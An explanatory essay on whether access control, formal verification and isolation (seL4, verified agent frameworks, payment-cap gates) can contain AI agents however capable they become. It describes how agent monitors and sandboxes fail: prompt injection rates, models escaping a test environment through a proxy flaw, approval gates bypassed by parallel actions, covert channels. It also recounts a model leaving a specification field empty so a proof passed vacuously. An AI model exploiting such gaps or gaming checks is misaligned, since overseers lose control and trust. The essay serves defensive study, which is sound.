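# Can access control constrain AI agents however capable they become?

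## What would it mean for security to hold whatever the agent's ability?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which programs may do what to which resources. The term covers both the rules and the mechanisms that enforce them, such as file permissions on a laptop, app permissions on a phone, and the barrier that keeps one customer's programs out of another's memory in a data centre. It was added to operating systems in the 1960s, when many people began to share one computer and needed protection from each other's mistakes and deliberate attacks. Engineers now apply the same mechanisms to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent's ability is how well it can find and carry out ways to reach a goal. (Much of the AI literature calls this "capability", but security engineers had already used that word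 for something else for decades.) Agents' ability keeps rising, so the open question is whether a limit on access still holds when the program it constrains is cleverer than the people who set it.

### Where the limit sits

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes the basic loop of an agent. A program shows the model the exchange so far and the available tools. If the model picks a tool, the program runs it, appends the result and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies in words instead of picking a tool. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who wants recent emails about an event summarised in a file. The model requests an email search, reads the results, and then requests a write to disk.

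At no point does the model touch the mailbox or the disk. Its output is a request, and nothing happens until other software acts on it. Access control sits in that gap. In Alhindi's design the model picks the next step, and the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, determines whether the step takes place. (The kernel is seL4, which comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness.)

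To do this the software needs a record of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, supplied what became the standard picture, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a program or the context it runs in, and a column for each resource. The cell A[i, j] holds the set of permissions that subject i has on resource j. For a small office with two agents it might look like this:

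| | Mailbox | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | owner, read, send | owner, read, pay |
| Mail agent | read | |
| Payment agent | | pay |

The empty cells matter most. Even if the mail agent reads about an unpaid bill and correctly concludes that someone should pay it, it can't pay the bill itself because its cell under "bank account" is empty.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. An owner can add entries to the column it owns, and other subjects can pass on a permission only if a "copy flag" marks it as transferable. Without such flags, nobody could stop a half-debugged subordinate program from giving access away.

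Most of the matrix is blank, so real systems rarely store it whole. They either store an access list with each resource, naming everyone who may use it, or have each program hold capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable reference to one resource together with the rights to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare it to a ticket, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea back to 1966. On seL4, programs can't forge tokens because the tokens lie in memory that no ordinary program can reach, and a program can only refer to them by position, such as the third token it holds.

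Both methods can record the same matrix, but they tend to give an agent different rights. Lists grant rights by identity, so an agent that runs under its user's name can do everything the user may do. With tokens, the agent gets only the rights somebody handed it. Older token systems trusted the holder to look after its tokens and to pass on copies with fewer rights when it delegated work. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a language-model agent should not be trusted in this way, and software outside the agent has to decide what each task may access.

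The usual rule for how much access that software should grant is least privilege, which means a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They also argued that access should be denied unless someone has granted it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that someone complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that nobody notices in normal use.

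*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies a stricter form of least privilege to agents. Permissions should fit the current task, change as the task changes, and grow only with explicit authorisation. Practice has lagged behind. Alhindi describes an agent that was reading issues in a public code repository while holding a credential for all of its owner's repositories. Data from the private ones ended up in public.

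### Walls and guards

Permissions are of little use if a program can bypass the check, so access control depends on isolation, which means running a program so that it can reach nothing outside except through defined openings. Saltzer and Schroeder begin with about the simplest form of isolation. A program can compute any memory address, but the hardware checks each address a against a stored base b and length n, and allows access only if b ≤ a < b + n. The program cannot change these values to reach more memory, because the instruction that loads them works only while a certain bit is on, and an ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor program at a fixed entry point.

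Modern forms of isolation vary in strength, depending mainly on how much the program still shares with its surroundings. A sandboxed process has lost most of its file and network access but shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. A container gives the program its own view of files and the network, usually on the same kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel but shares the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides up the hardware. A separate computer may share only a network with other computers. A disconnected computer has no network connection, but someone still has to carry work in and results out.

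Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses different kinds of isolation for different products, as its *How we contain Claude across products* explains. Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers is kept in a container, the coding tool on a developer's laptop uses a sandboxed process, and the tool for general office work uses a virtual machine. This is partly because a developer can judge a shell command but an office worker usually can't, and so needs stronger isolation that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. As a side effect, the virtual machine stopped corporate security software on the same computer from seeing what went on inside it.

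An agent behind a wall with no door does no useful work. The component that guards the door is the reference monitor, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what it has to satisfy. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Earlier defences had aimed at keeping outsiders out. Anderson's panel assumed instead a malicious user who was already inside and entitled to write and run arbitrary programs, which is not a bad description of an AI agent with a code interpreter. They arrived at three requirements:

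1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The other two conditions depend on the third, because without complete analysis nobody knows whether they are true. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so that code counted as part of the monitor. It came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Alhindi puts the seL4 kernel at about 10,000 lines.

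For agents, the second requirement is often the harder one to meet. Many products check only the model's tool calls against a policy. If one of the tools runs code, the agent can write a script with effects that no tool call describes. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places the monitor at the isolation boundary, where the effects of tool calls and scripts appear as the same kind of event.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, including the monitor, the hardware beneath it, the compiler that built it and the policy it enforces. Christodorescu and colleagues complain that agent systems routinely include the model too. They point out that if a monitor refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Many designs keep the model out of the trusted base. The review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) lists twelve permission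 systems with deterministic enforcement, and it doesn't count enforcement as deterministic if a language model writes the enforcement code.

### Why reasoning does not supply a permission

Saltzer and Schroeder made the central argument in 1975 by calculating the work needed to guess a password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. Someone typing guesses at a terminal would need a very long time to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Overcoming this kind of barrier takes only effort, so it gives less protection against a more capable attacker. But this calculation doesn't apply to many access-control mechanisms, because "defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible". The attacker can then only proceed indirectly, by waiting for the hardware to fail or looking for a mistake in the mechanism's implementation.

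An example from Lampson shows what "logically impossible" means in practice. Suppose processes can communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each message. If process 6389 sends 31, 45, 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. However intelligent the sender is, it can choose only the last three numbers and cannot influence the first.

The same goes for an agent without a permission. Alhindi built a team of agents for a firm's accounts department, in which the email agent has only one channel, to the inbox. If a message persuades that agent to pay someone, the agent has no means of making the payment, however thoroughly it was convinced and however capable the model is. The argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

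Training a model to behave, or "Train the model to never do X" as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs. One example is prompt injection, where text planted in what an agent reads steers it into following someone else's instructions. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, these attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Those rates are low for a trained behaviour, but they rise as the attacker persists. An empty cell in the matrix still grants no access, however many attempts the attacker makes.

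Ability still matters, because a more capable agent will search the enforcing code for mistakes faster and more thoroughly than any human. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody could reliably estimate how long such a search takes. The argument supports only the narrower claim that the search succeeds only if there is a mistake to find.

### Conditional guarantees and perfect security

People who argue about whether software can contain a very able agent often have two different claims in mind. One is a conditional guarantee, which has the form

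$$(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every agent, every effect obeys the policy,}$$

where the A's are stated assumptions: the processor works as its manual describes, the monitor's code is correct, every effect passes through the monitor. The other claim is perfect security, which drops everything to the left of the arrow. There is then no way, under any circumstances, to break the policy, and no assumption left that could turn out false.

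In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) offer a conditional guarantee for the software layer through which an agent acts. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, whatever the cause. The guarantee does not require trusting the model, its prompts or its training, but it does require trusting the policy, the proof checker, the compiler, and the assumption that every external effect goes through the interface they modelled.

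None of these authors seriously claims perfect security, though some of the optimists' wording can suggest it. A contributor to the forum discussion *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* writes that "unhackable systems are very possible", because vulnerabilities are not omnipresent and each one comes from a broken assumption or a coding mistake that someone introduced. Proofs can reasonably aim to rule out the coding mistakes, but by including broken assumptions, the contributor concedes that security depends on the assumptions holding.

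*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows that no observation can establish that a system is secure. A break-in proves that a system is insecure, but even fifteen years without one don't prove that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Formal proofs can't establish security unconditionally either, since each starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. A proof that certain measures suffice under those assumptions is still worth having, and Herley is explicit that the analysis exposes no unknown defect in formal methods.

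Security is a negative requirement, because showing that nothing bad can happen requires anticipating every threat. Saltzer and Schroeder observed this, and warned that designers who attend only to protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, may come to trust the whole system more than it deserves. The post *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* offers a partial answer to the problem of anticipating threats. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and someone has proved that it outputs only positive numbers. An attacker who could run their own code inside it could make it output zero. The proof rules that out, so it rules out every such attack, including those nobody has invented. The defender had to describe only what the service may do. But this works only for threats that violate the specification, and the post mentions secrets leaking through timing as something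 people forget to specify.

If an agent breaks a policy that has a conditional guarantee, at least one of the guarantee's assumptions was false. The escape doesn't refute the guarantee, though it may well show that the assumptions were too demanding. Some assumptions are themselves about ability. Böhme (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of RSA encryption, which is secure on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. The assumption that operators will not be talked into anything is of the same sort. A guarantee is independent of the agent's ability only if all its assumptions are, and a proof can fail that test even if it doesn't mention the model's training or intentions.

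### Where a limit can fail

The most obvious assumption that could be false is that the enforcing software works correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the package proxy, which was their only way out. Alhindi writes that "the agents were limited, and what failed was the limit." Software that has been in use for years can have flaws too. Moon and Varshney cite one that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a program raise its own privileges. In Anthropic's experience, though, the widely used hypervisors and sandboxes held, and the weak parts were the ones the company had built around them.

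A policy can also be wrong even when the software enforces it exactly. Anthropic let its office agent contact Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work otherwise, and an outside researcher showed that a user's files could be sent through that permitted address to a stranger's account. Getting the policy right is harder for agents than for ordinary apps, because an app's developer knows in advance what the app is for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. Least privilege would allow the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, a person or program has to work out new permissions while the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Permissions also cannot prevent some errors. An agent whose job is to approve invoices can approve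 a false one, and no check in Alhindi's system would detect it.

Data can also leak through channels that nobody modelled. Böhme recounts that five years after researchers proved that the seL4 kernel lets information flow only where its policy permits, the discovery of Spectre showed that processors could leak data across security boundaries as a by-product of executing instructions they guess will be needed. The proof covered only the kernel, so it did not rule out a leak in the chip. Security engineers call such a path a covert channel when a program uses it to send information out.

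The last item on the list is people, whose behavior no theorem covers. Anderson's concept assumed that the system identifies its users correctly and that somebody guards the building. An agent that lacks a permission can still ask a person for it. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. The company first responded by putting the tool in a sandbox where most actions needed no approval, which reduced the number of requests by 84%.

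## How can a limit be proved for every possible agent?

Nobody can test access control against every agent, especially agents that don't exist yet. A proof can still cover them all because it considers every request an agent could send, and the software that receives the requests determines what counts as one.

### A cap of 100 euros a day

Take a gate that lets an agent pay out at most 100 euros a day. The agent can send only requests of the form pay(r, x), where r is a recipient and x is a positive whole number of cents. Only the gate holds the credentials for the account. It stores one number, s, the total it has paid since midnight, and handles every request by the same rule:

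$$\text{if } s + x \le 10{,}000, \text{ set } s := s + x \text{ and pay } x \text{ to } r; \text{ otherwise do nothing.}$$

At midnight, by a clock the agent cannot set, s goes back to 0.

The proof that s never exceeds 10,000 is by induction over requests. At the start, s is 0. Suppose s is within the cap when a request arrives. If the gate refuses, s doesn't change. If the gate pays, s becomes s + x, which the gate has just checked is within the cap. At midnight, s can only fall. So s is within the cap after any number of requests.

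With a limit of 100 euros, an agent that asks for 60, 50, 40 and 1 euros gets only the 60 and the 40. Splitting the sum doesn't help, since ten thousand payments of one cent also come to 100 euros. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used current models to attack a formal checker for money transfers, including by splitting transfers up and trying to change the rules. None of the attacks succeeded, and the checker blocked no legitimate transfers. For the simple gate above, the induction shows that even a more capable model couldn't exceed the limit.

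The argument holds for an agent of any ability, but it depends on the form of the requests. If x could be negative, a request to pay −1,000 euros would pass the check and lower s, and the agent could then pay out 1,100 euros.

The recipient r doesn't appear in the check either, so the cap doesn't restrict who gets the money. An agent that sends 100 euros to a fraudster every day, or 36,500 euros a year, complies. So does one that pays 100 euros at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01. The owner can restrict payments to a list of approved recipients, and the induction still works with this extra condition, but someone has to think of adding it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) instead uses a daily cap for each recipient. That cap alone doesn't limit the total if the agent can keep naming new recipients.

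*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a more general version by the same induction. Its monitor checks that each action has a target in scope, is of an allowed kind, is not forbidden by any rule, fits within the budget, and sends any declared data only to an approved destination. In the paper's example, an agent is hired to probe a client's website with a budget of 10,000 web requests. A hostile page contains instructions to send the agent's findings to a stranger's server. The monitor blocks the attempt because the server is out of scope, whatever the agent's reason.

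### An oracle in place of the model

Moon and Varshney extend this kind of argument from a single gate to an agent framework, the program that runs the agent's loop and carries out its actions. They start from a typed action space, a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts, with a fixed type for each argument. For the payment gate, this space would be the set of all pairs (r, x).

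For the proof, Moon and Varshney replace the model with a procedure that has a declared return type and no body, which they call an oracle. The proof checker therefore has to allow for any action in the action space at every step, a treatment verification researchers call "havoc". The oracle can base each choice on everything that has happened so far, so the proof covers agents that learn from refusals or plan a hundred steps ahead. It also covers a model that picks at random, because each outcome of the randomness is another sequence of actions.

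The framework answers each action with a boundary event, such as a file read or a tool call. If it refuses the action, it emits an event with no effect. The policy is a condition on one step,

$$\Pi(s, a, e, s'),$$

where s is the state before the step, a the action the oracle chose, e the boundary event and s′ the state afterwards. Because e is in the condition, the policy constrains what the framework does to the outside world as well as what it writes in its records.

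Real programs are too messy to reason about directly in this way. The payment gate above has one number as its state, but a working version might keep a dated list of payments, add up today's entries at each request and send a formatted order to a bank. Moon and Varshney therefore use two systems: an abstract one that is simple enough for a proof, and a concrete one that describes how the program operates. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

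- **Start.** The two initial states correspond. For the payment gate, s = 0 corresponds to an empty list.
- **Step.** If the states correspond and the concrete system takes a step on action a, the abstract system can take a step on the same a, after which the states correspond again and the two events match.
- **Policy.** If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete one.

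To match the abstract system, a program must not be able to do anything that system forbids, but it doesn't have to do everything the system permits.

The soundness theorem has two assumptions. One is that the abstract system obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the other is that the concrete system refines it. The conclusion is that every step of the concrete system obeys the policy, whichever oracle chooses the actions. The proof goes like this:

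1. Pick any agent and any run of the concrete system with it. The run contains some sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. The initial states correspond, by the start condition.
3. If the states correspond before action aᵢ, the step condition supplies an abstract step on the same aᵢ, and the states correspond afterwards. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the agent's actions.
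4. The abstract system obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so it does for this one.
5. The policy condition carries that result back to the concrete run, step by step.

The agent appears only in the first line of the proof, as the source of a sequence. A superintelligent agent would produce a different sequence from today's models, but the proof covers that sequence too.

### What the PocketFlow proof covers

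Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines that has the same basic loop as larger ones. The policy allows the agent to read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a set number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled the checked program to Python.

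Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. The researchers ran this process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Because Dafny checks the proofs, it doesn't matter much that an AI wrote them. The AI-written specifications are a greater concern, because no proof checker can verify that a specification describes what people want.

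In one run of the document workflow, the agent was supposed to open only approved documents, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model had access to the program's code in this run, identified the mismatch, and left the field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded. The proof passed all three of the researchers' quality checks but placed no limit on which documents the agent could open. When the model did not have access to the code, it recorded documents in the tool-call field, so the rule did constrain them.

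The trusted base includes the policy, the proof checker, the compiler, the definitions that match abstract states and events to concrete ones, and the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action. The theorem concerns a mathematical description of the program that leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware. The researchers could check the compiled Python only by running it on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it let through only the permitted ones.

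The guarantee's value also depends on which actions the framework offers. PocketFlow has four kinds. If a framework offers an action that runs any command on the computer, a proof about which actions it accepts rules out almost nothing. Moon and Varshney conclude that designers should keep the interface narrow. This is good advice, but a narrow interface also prevents agents from doing much of what people want them for.

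### Does every effect pass through the gate?

The induction takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity: every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. If the agent has its own copy of the bank password, it could bypass the payment gate and empty the account, even though payments through the gate never exceed the cap.

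This assumption is hard to satisfy in real systems. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. Its author had claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the check, but withdrew the claim after a recount. The recount found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the check, ten were harmless, and six had no check.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which let a developer require human approval before a sensitive action. In all five, the approval gate paused only its own branch of the work. If the agent had requested another action in parallel, that action could go ahead while the human was still deciding, and rejecting it afterwards was useless. When live models chose the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, without any attacker. On more realistic customer-service tasks,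 the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw didn't appear. Khan's remedy, a separate gate outside the framework, stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write, but it too works only if every effect goes through it.

Moving the gate outwards, as *Kairos* does, catches more paths but may expose less of what passes along each one. For example, the website-testing agent of David and colleagues is allowed to use only two web request methods, GET and HEAD. A monitor in the operating system can detect an encrypted connection to some address, but the encryption hides the method. That check has to happen before encryption, closer to the agent, and something else has to stop the agent from opening its own connections.

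*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shows where a proof covering every agent relies on isolation. In its design, the agent must attach to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract whatever the tool's outcome. Greater ability only helps the agent find valid proofs of harder statements. These proofs require a description of everything that can happen while a tool runs. If the agent could act directly during that time, for example by deleting messages while a tool reads the mailbox, the description would depend on which agent was present, and someone would have to model that agent or allow for everything any agent could do. When the agent is isolated, anything that happens while a tool runs could also have happened with no agent there, so engineers can examine each tool once and reuse the result for every agent.

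They also distinguish between what the gate records and what actually happens. If a transfer of 100 euros costs 2 euros in fees, the gate's records can show that it kept to its cap of 100 even though the owner paid 102. The remedy is to count each payment at the most it could cost and to record it before sending the order. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions with a formally proved core, applies a similar rule by counting an attempt against the quota even if nobody knows whether it went through. If a gate waited for confirmation before counting a payment, it could pay twice when a confirmation got lost.

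Moon and Varshney respond to the worry about exclusivity by recommending that verification be layered with isolation. The verified framework stops forbidden effects at the agent's interface, and a sandbox underneath limits the damage from bugs or bypasses. The advice is sound, but it understates the sandbox's role. If the agent's process can open a network connection by itself, effect exclusivity is false and the theorem doesn't apply to the deployment at all. The sandbox is what makes the assumption true, and Moon and Varshney's own ranking gives ordinary sandboxes only an "empirical" guarantee, the weakest of three grades. The combination is therefore only as strong as the sandbox, unless somebody proves the sandbox correct too, as researchers have done for a few operating-system kernels.

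They also argue that their assumptions, unlike those behind alignment training, don't become less reliable as models become more capable. They are right that capability doesn't affect whether an unguarded path exists, but a more capable agent can find one sooner.

Full isolation isn't always necessary. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent may keep direct access to a service if the policy allows everything the agent could do there. For example, an agent could hold a bank card itself if the bank enforced the 100-euro limit. The bank would then be the gate, and the assumption about the gate would apply to the bank.

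### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect gate with no way around it can't enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a single run of a program and stop it when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. For a policy to be enforceable in this way, three things must be true:

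- Each run is acceptable or not by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once part of a run is unacceptable, nothing that happens later can put it right. (The run might end there.)
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". The payment cap is one, because any run that breaks it does so at a particular payment, which the gate can block. Access control policies in general are safety properties for the same reason.

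"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. A missing confirmation could still arrive, so the monitor can never tell that a run has broken the rule. Ray shows that the monitor can't solve this by blocking payments. A payment can't be taken back once it has gone out, but blocking it would also block runs in which the confirmation would have come. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, though Schneider notes that a monitor can't enforce a deadline in seconds by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. Basin and colleagues (2012) later extended the theory to separate events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate that can act by itself has more options. In the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, the gate holds the client's money and starts a refund if the deadline arrives before the work is done.

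Information flow fails the condition about single runs. Suppose an agent knows a secret and pays a florist 40 euros. The amount reveals something to anyone who knows the arrangement if the agent would have paid 41 had the secret been different, but nothing if it would have paid 40 either way. The monitor sees a payment of 40 euros in both cases. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this to the guardrails now used for language-model agents, which are monitors of the kind Schneider described and have the same limit.

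A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that also prevents the leak. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule also blocks many innocent messages, and it works only if "send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, which is the problem of unguarded paths again.

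Making the rules stricter never violates a safety property. A gate that refuses everything satisfies every safety property, so a safety proof doesn't show that the agent behind the gate can do anything useful.

### Truth and other matters of content

Suppose the agent may send emails to customers, and its owner wants them to be true. This differs somewhat from the problem with "eventually", because a false email is a bad event at a definite moment. The gate can check the recipient, the size and the number of emails sent today, but whether the text is true depends on what it means and on facts the gate has no record of. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason. In the model of David and colleagues, the monitor doesn't see the text, so an honest email and a fraudulent one to the same address can look identical.

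Developers can put a second model in the gate to judge the text. Ciliberto and colleagues allow for this in an example where a travel agency's agent books a family's trip. The two parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt for rating hotels, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The gate can enforce that rule exactly, but the guarantee covers only the rating, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that someone could write a hotel's description to get a high rating from the model.

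Ray treats such judges statistically. For a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions, and combining judges that work from the same information can't lower it further. Developers can measure a judge's error rate on ordinary cases, but they can't assume the same rate for text written to fool the judge. A more persuasive agent will get more past the judge, so a rule about content, unlike the payment cap, becomes weaker as agents become more capable.

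## Can the software that enforces the limit be free of exploitable flaws?

The 100-euro cap holds for every agent only if the gate's code runs as written and no other program can alter the gate's memory. Both conditions depend on the kernel, which controls the whole machine, so one kernel flaw can invalidate everything proved about the programs running on it. Ordinary kernels have many flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, concludes that mainstream operating systems must each have thousands of faults, based on their tens of millions of lines of code and a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines.

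An agent that searches code better than any human will find more of these faults than people have found. For a limit to hold however capable the agent is, the software that enforces it must therefore have no exploitable flaws. The best evidence on whether anyone can build such software comes from seL4, the kernel that Alhindi's accounts-department agents run on.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

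seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as switching between programs, mapping memory and passing messages. File systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps it down to 10,000 to 12,000 lines, about a thousandth of the size of a conventional kernel.

The central theorem, functional correctness, is that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification of the kernel allows. Its proof has the same structure as the PocketFlow proof. The specification is the abstract system, the C code refines it, and programs running on the kernel may make any calls in any order. The researchers completed the proof in the Isabelle proof assistant on 29 July 2009. For some processors, other tools then prove that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

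Code can match a bad specification, so researchers also proved that the specification has three security properties, which carry over to the code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a program without authorisation can't change data (integrity), learn about other programs (confidentiality) or interfere with their use of resources (availability). Availability is partly due to an unusual design decision. When the kernel needs memory to serve a program, the program has to supply it from its own share, so it can't use up other programs' memory.

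*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, illustrates integrity with two components. Component A's only right over component B is to send it messages. Whatever A does, including any calls it makes to the kernel, it can change only itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's waiting thread. The integrity theorem places no condition on the code inside A, so it also applies if A is an AI agent.

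The record since 2009 fits the theorems. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code, where the rule of thumb would predict ten to thirty bugs. These figures come from the people who maintain seL4, but they also report their failures. Unverified versions of the kernel, written by the same community, have had defects even when mature. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, has a similar record. Researchers tested it with random programs for about six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tried.

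### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

All this depends on a list of assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct. Most of them handle entry to and exit from the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
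- The code that manages the processor's caches is correct and has no side effects on the kernel.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself is running. The researchers proved the conditions they think this requires, but no proof checker can tell them whether they thought of every condition.
- Devices that write to memory directly, such as disks and network cards, are absent or well behaved.
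- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation says plainly that it doesn't, because timing is missing.

The proofs also assume that ordinary logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked them correctly, but the Foundation advises anyone with concerns to focus on the assumptions listed above.

The seL4 proofs also apply only to particular builds of the kernel on particular processors, all using a single processor core. In 2026 researchers completed the full set of security proofs for 64-bit Arm. For the 64-bit x86 processors found in most servers, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but neither integrity nor confidentiality. The confidentiality theorem, as presented by NICTA (2013), the Australian institute that developed seL4, also required that devices have no direct memory access,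 that device interrupts not be passed on to programs, and that the channels between partitions not change. Most of these proofs would not cover a company that starts and stops agent sandboxes on demand on multi-core x86 servers.

Flaws made public in July 2026 showed that verifying a kernel's code doesn't verify the whole system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), every earlier version for 32-bit Arm had a flaw in cache maintenance that let a program with certain memory rights crash the whole machine. The flaw affected verified configurations but didn't contradict the theorems, which assume correct cache maintenance. A second critical flaw, in an unverified x86 configuration, let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel.

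So the claim of zero defects in verified code is true, but people who chose a verified configuration still had a critical flaw from the day they installed it. Because the assumptions were listed, though, someone auditing the kernel could concentrate on a couple of thousand lines and the hardware, which is far less work than auditing Linux.

### The attack on the helicopter

In 2013 a red team of professional penetration testers, hired by the US defence research agency DARPA, attacked Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. They gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. Its designers had built it for safety rather than security.

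Under a DARPA programme called HACMS, Boeing engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer on seL4. This computer talks to the ground station and handles the camera, while a separate computer controls the flight. The engineers first moved the existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine, which did not by itself improve security. They then split the software into parts with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts in a language that rules out many kinds of memory error. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

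In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission under attack, with a safety pilot on board. The red team had all the code and documentation, and access to all external communications. The researchers had also given it full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful break-in. The red team compromised some subsystems but couldn't get out of the virtual machine or affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. From the virtual machine, it could at most send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives from the camera.

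An AI agent that has taken over its own sandbox would be in much the same position as that red team. But surviving one group of human attackers for a limited time is weak evidence that the system would withstand a much more able attacker. Evidence for that has to come from the integrity theorem. The test could check things the theorem doesn't cover, such as whether the engineers had forgotten a channel between two parts. Heiser adds that at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited attendees to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody compromised the system.

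According to the article, the step from the kernel's theorems to the claim that the helicopter flies safely was argued informally, not proved. The method also works only for properties that the arrangement of parts and channels can enforce, and it becomes less useful if that arrangement changes while the system is running. An agent doing office work needs different channels for each task, whereas a helicopter's camera needs the same few on every flight.

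### The case that the defender can win

In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher known as davidad, said the HACMS programme had shown that people can build software completely free of exploitable bugs. Dalrymple said that if attackers and defenders both reach the greatest ability possible, then in software "the defender just wins". Dalrymple made exceptions for supply-chain tampering, electromagnetic attacks and physical access, and thought it less clear that anyone could secure hardware against the last two.

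HACMS showed that a few well-made parts can keep flaws elsewhere from mattering, not that a whole system can be free of flaws. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, and the camera's virtual machine ran a stock Linux that everyone assumed was exploitable. For containing an agent, this may be a more useful result than a flawless system, since nobody has to perfect the software the agent runs.

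The theoretical part of the claim is stronger, and it rests on a difference between physical walls and digital ones. Enough force will break any physical wall. The hardware's check on memory addresses either lets an address through or blocks it, and an attacker can't change the result by applying more force. Supporters of this view think software is insecure mainly because programs have to cooperate, so people make openings in these boundaries and do it badly. They also point out that attacking one more computer takes almost no extra effort. Increasing the effort an attack requires, which is how most physical security works, is therefore a poor defence in software.

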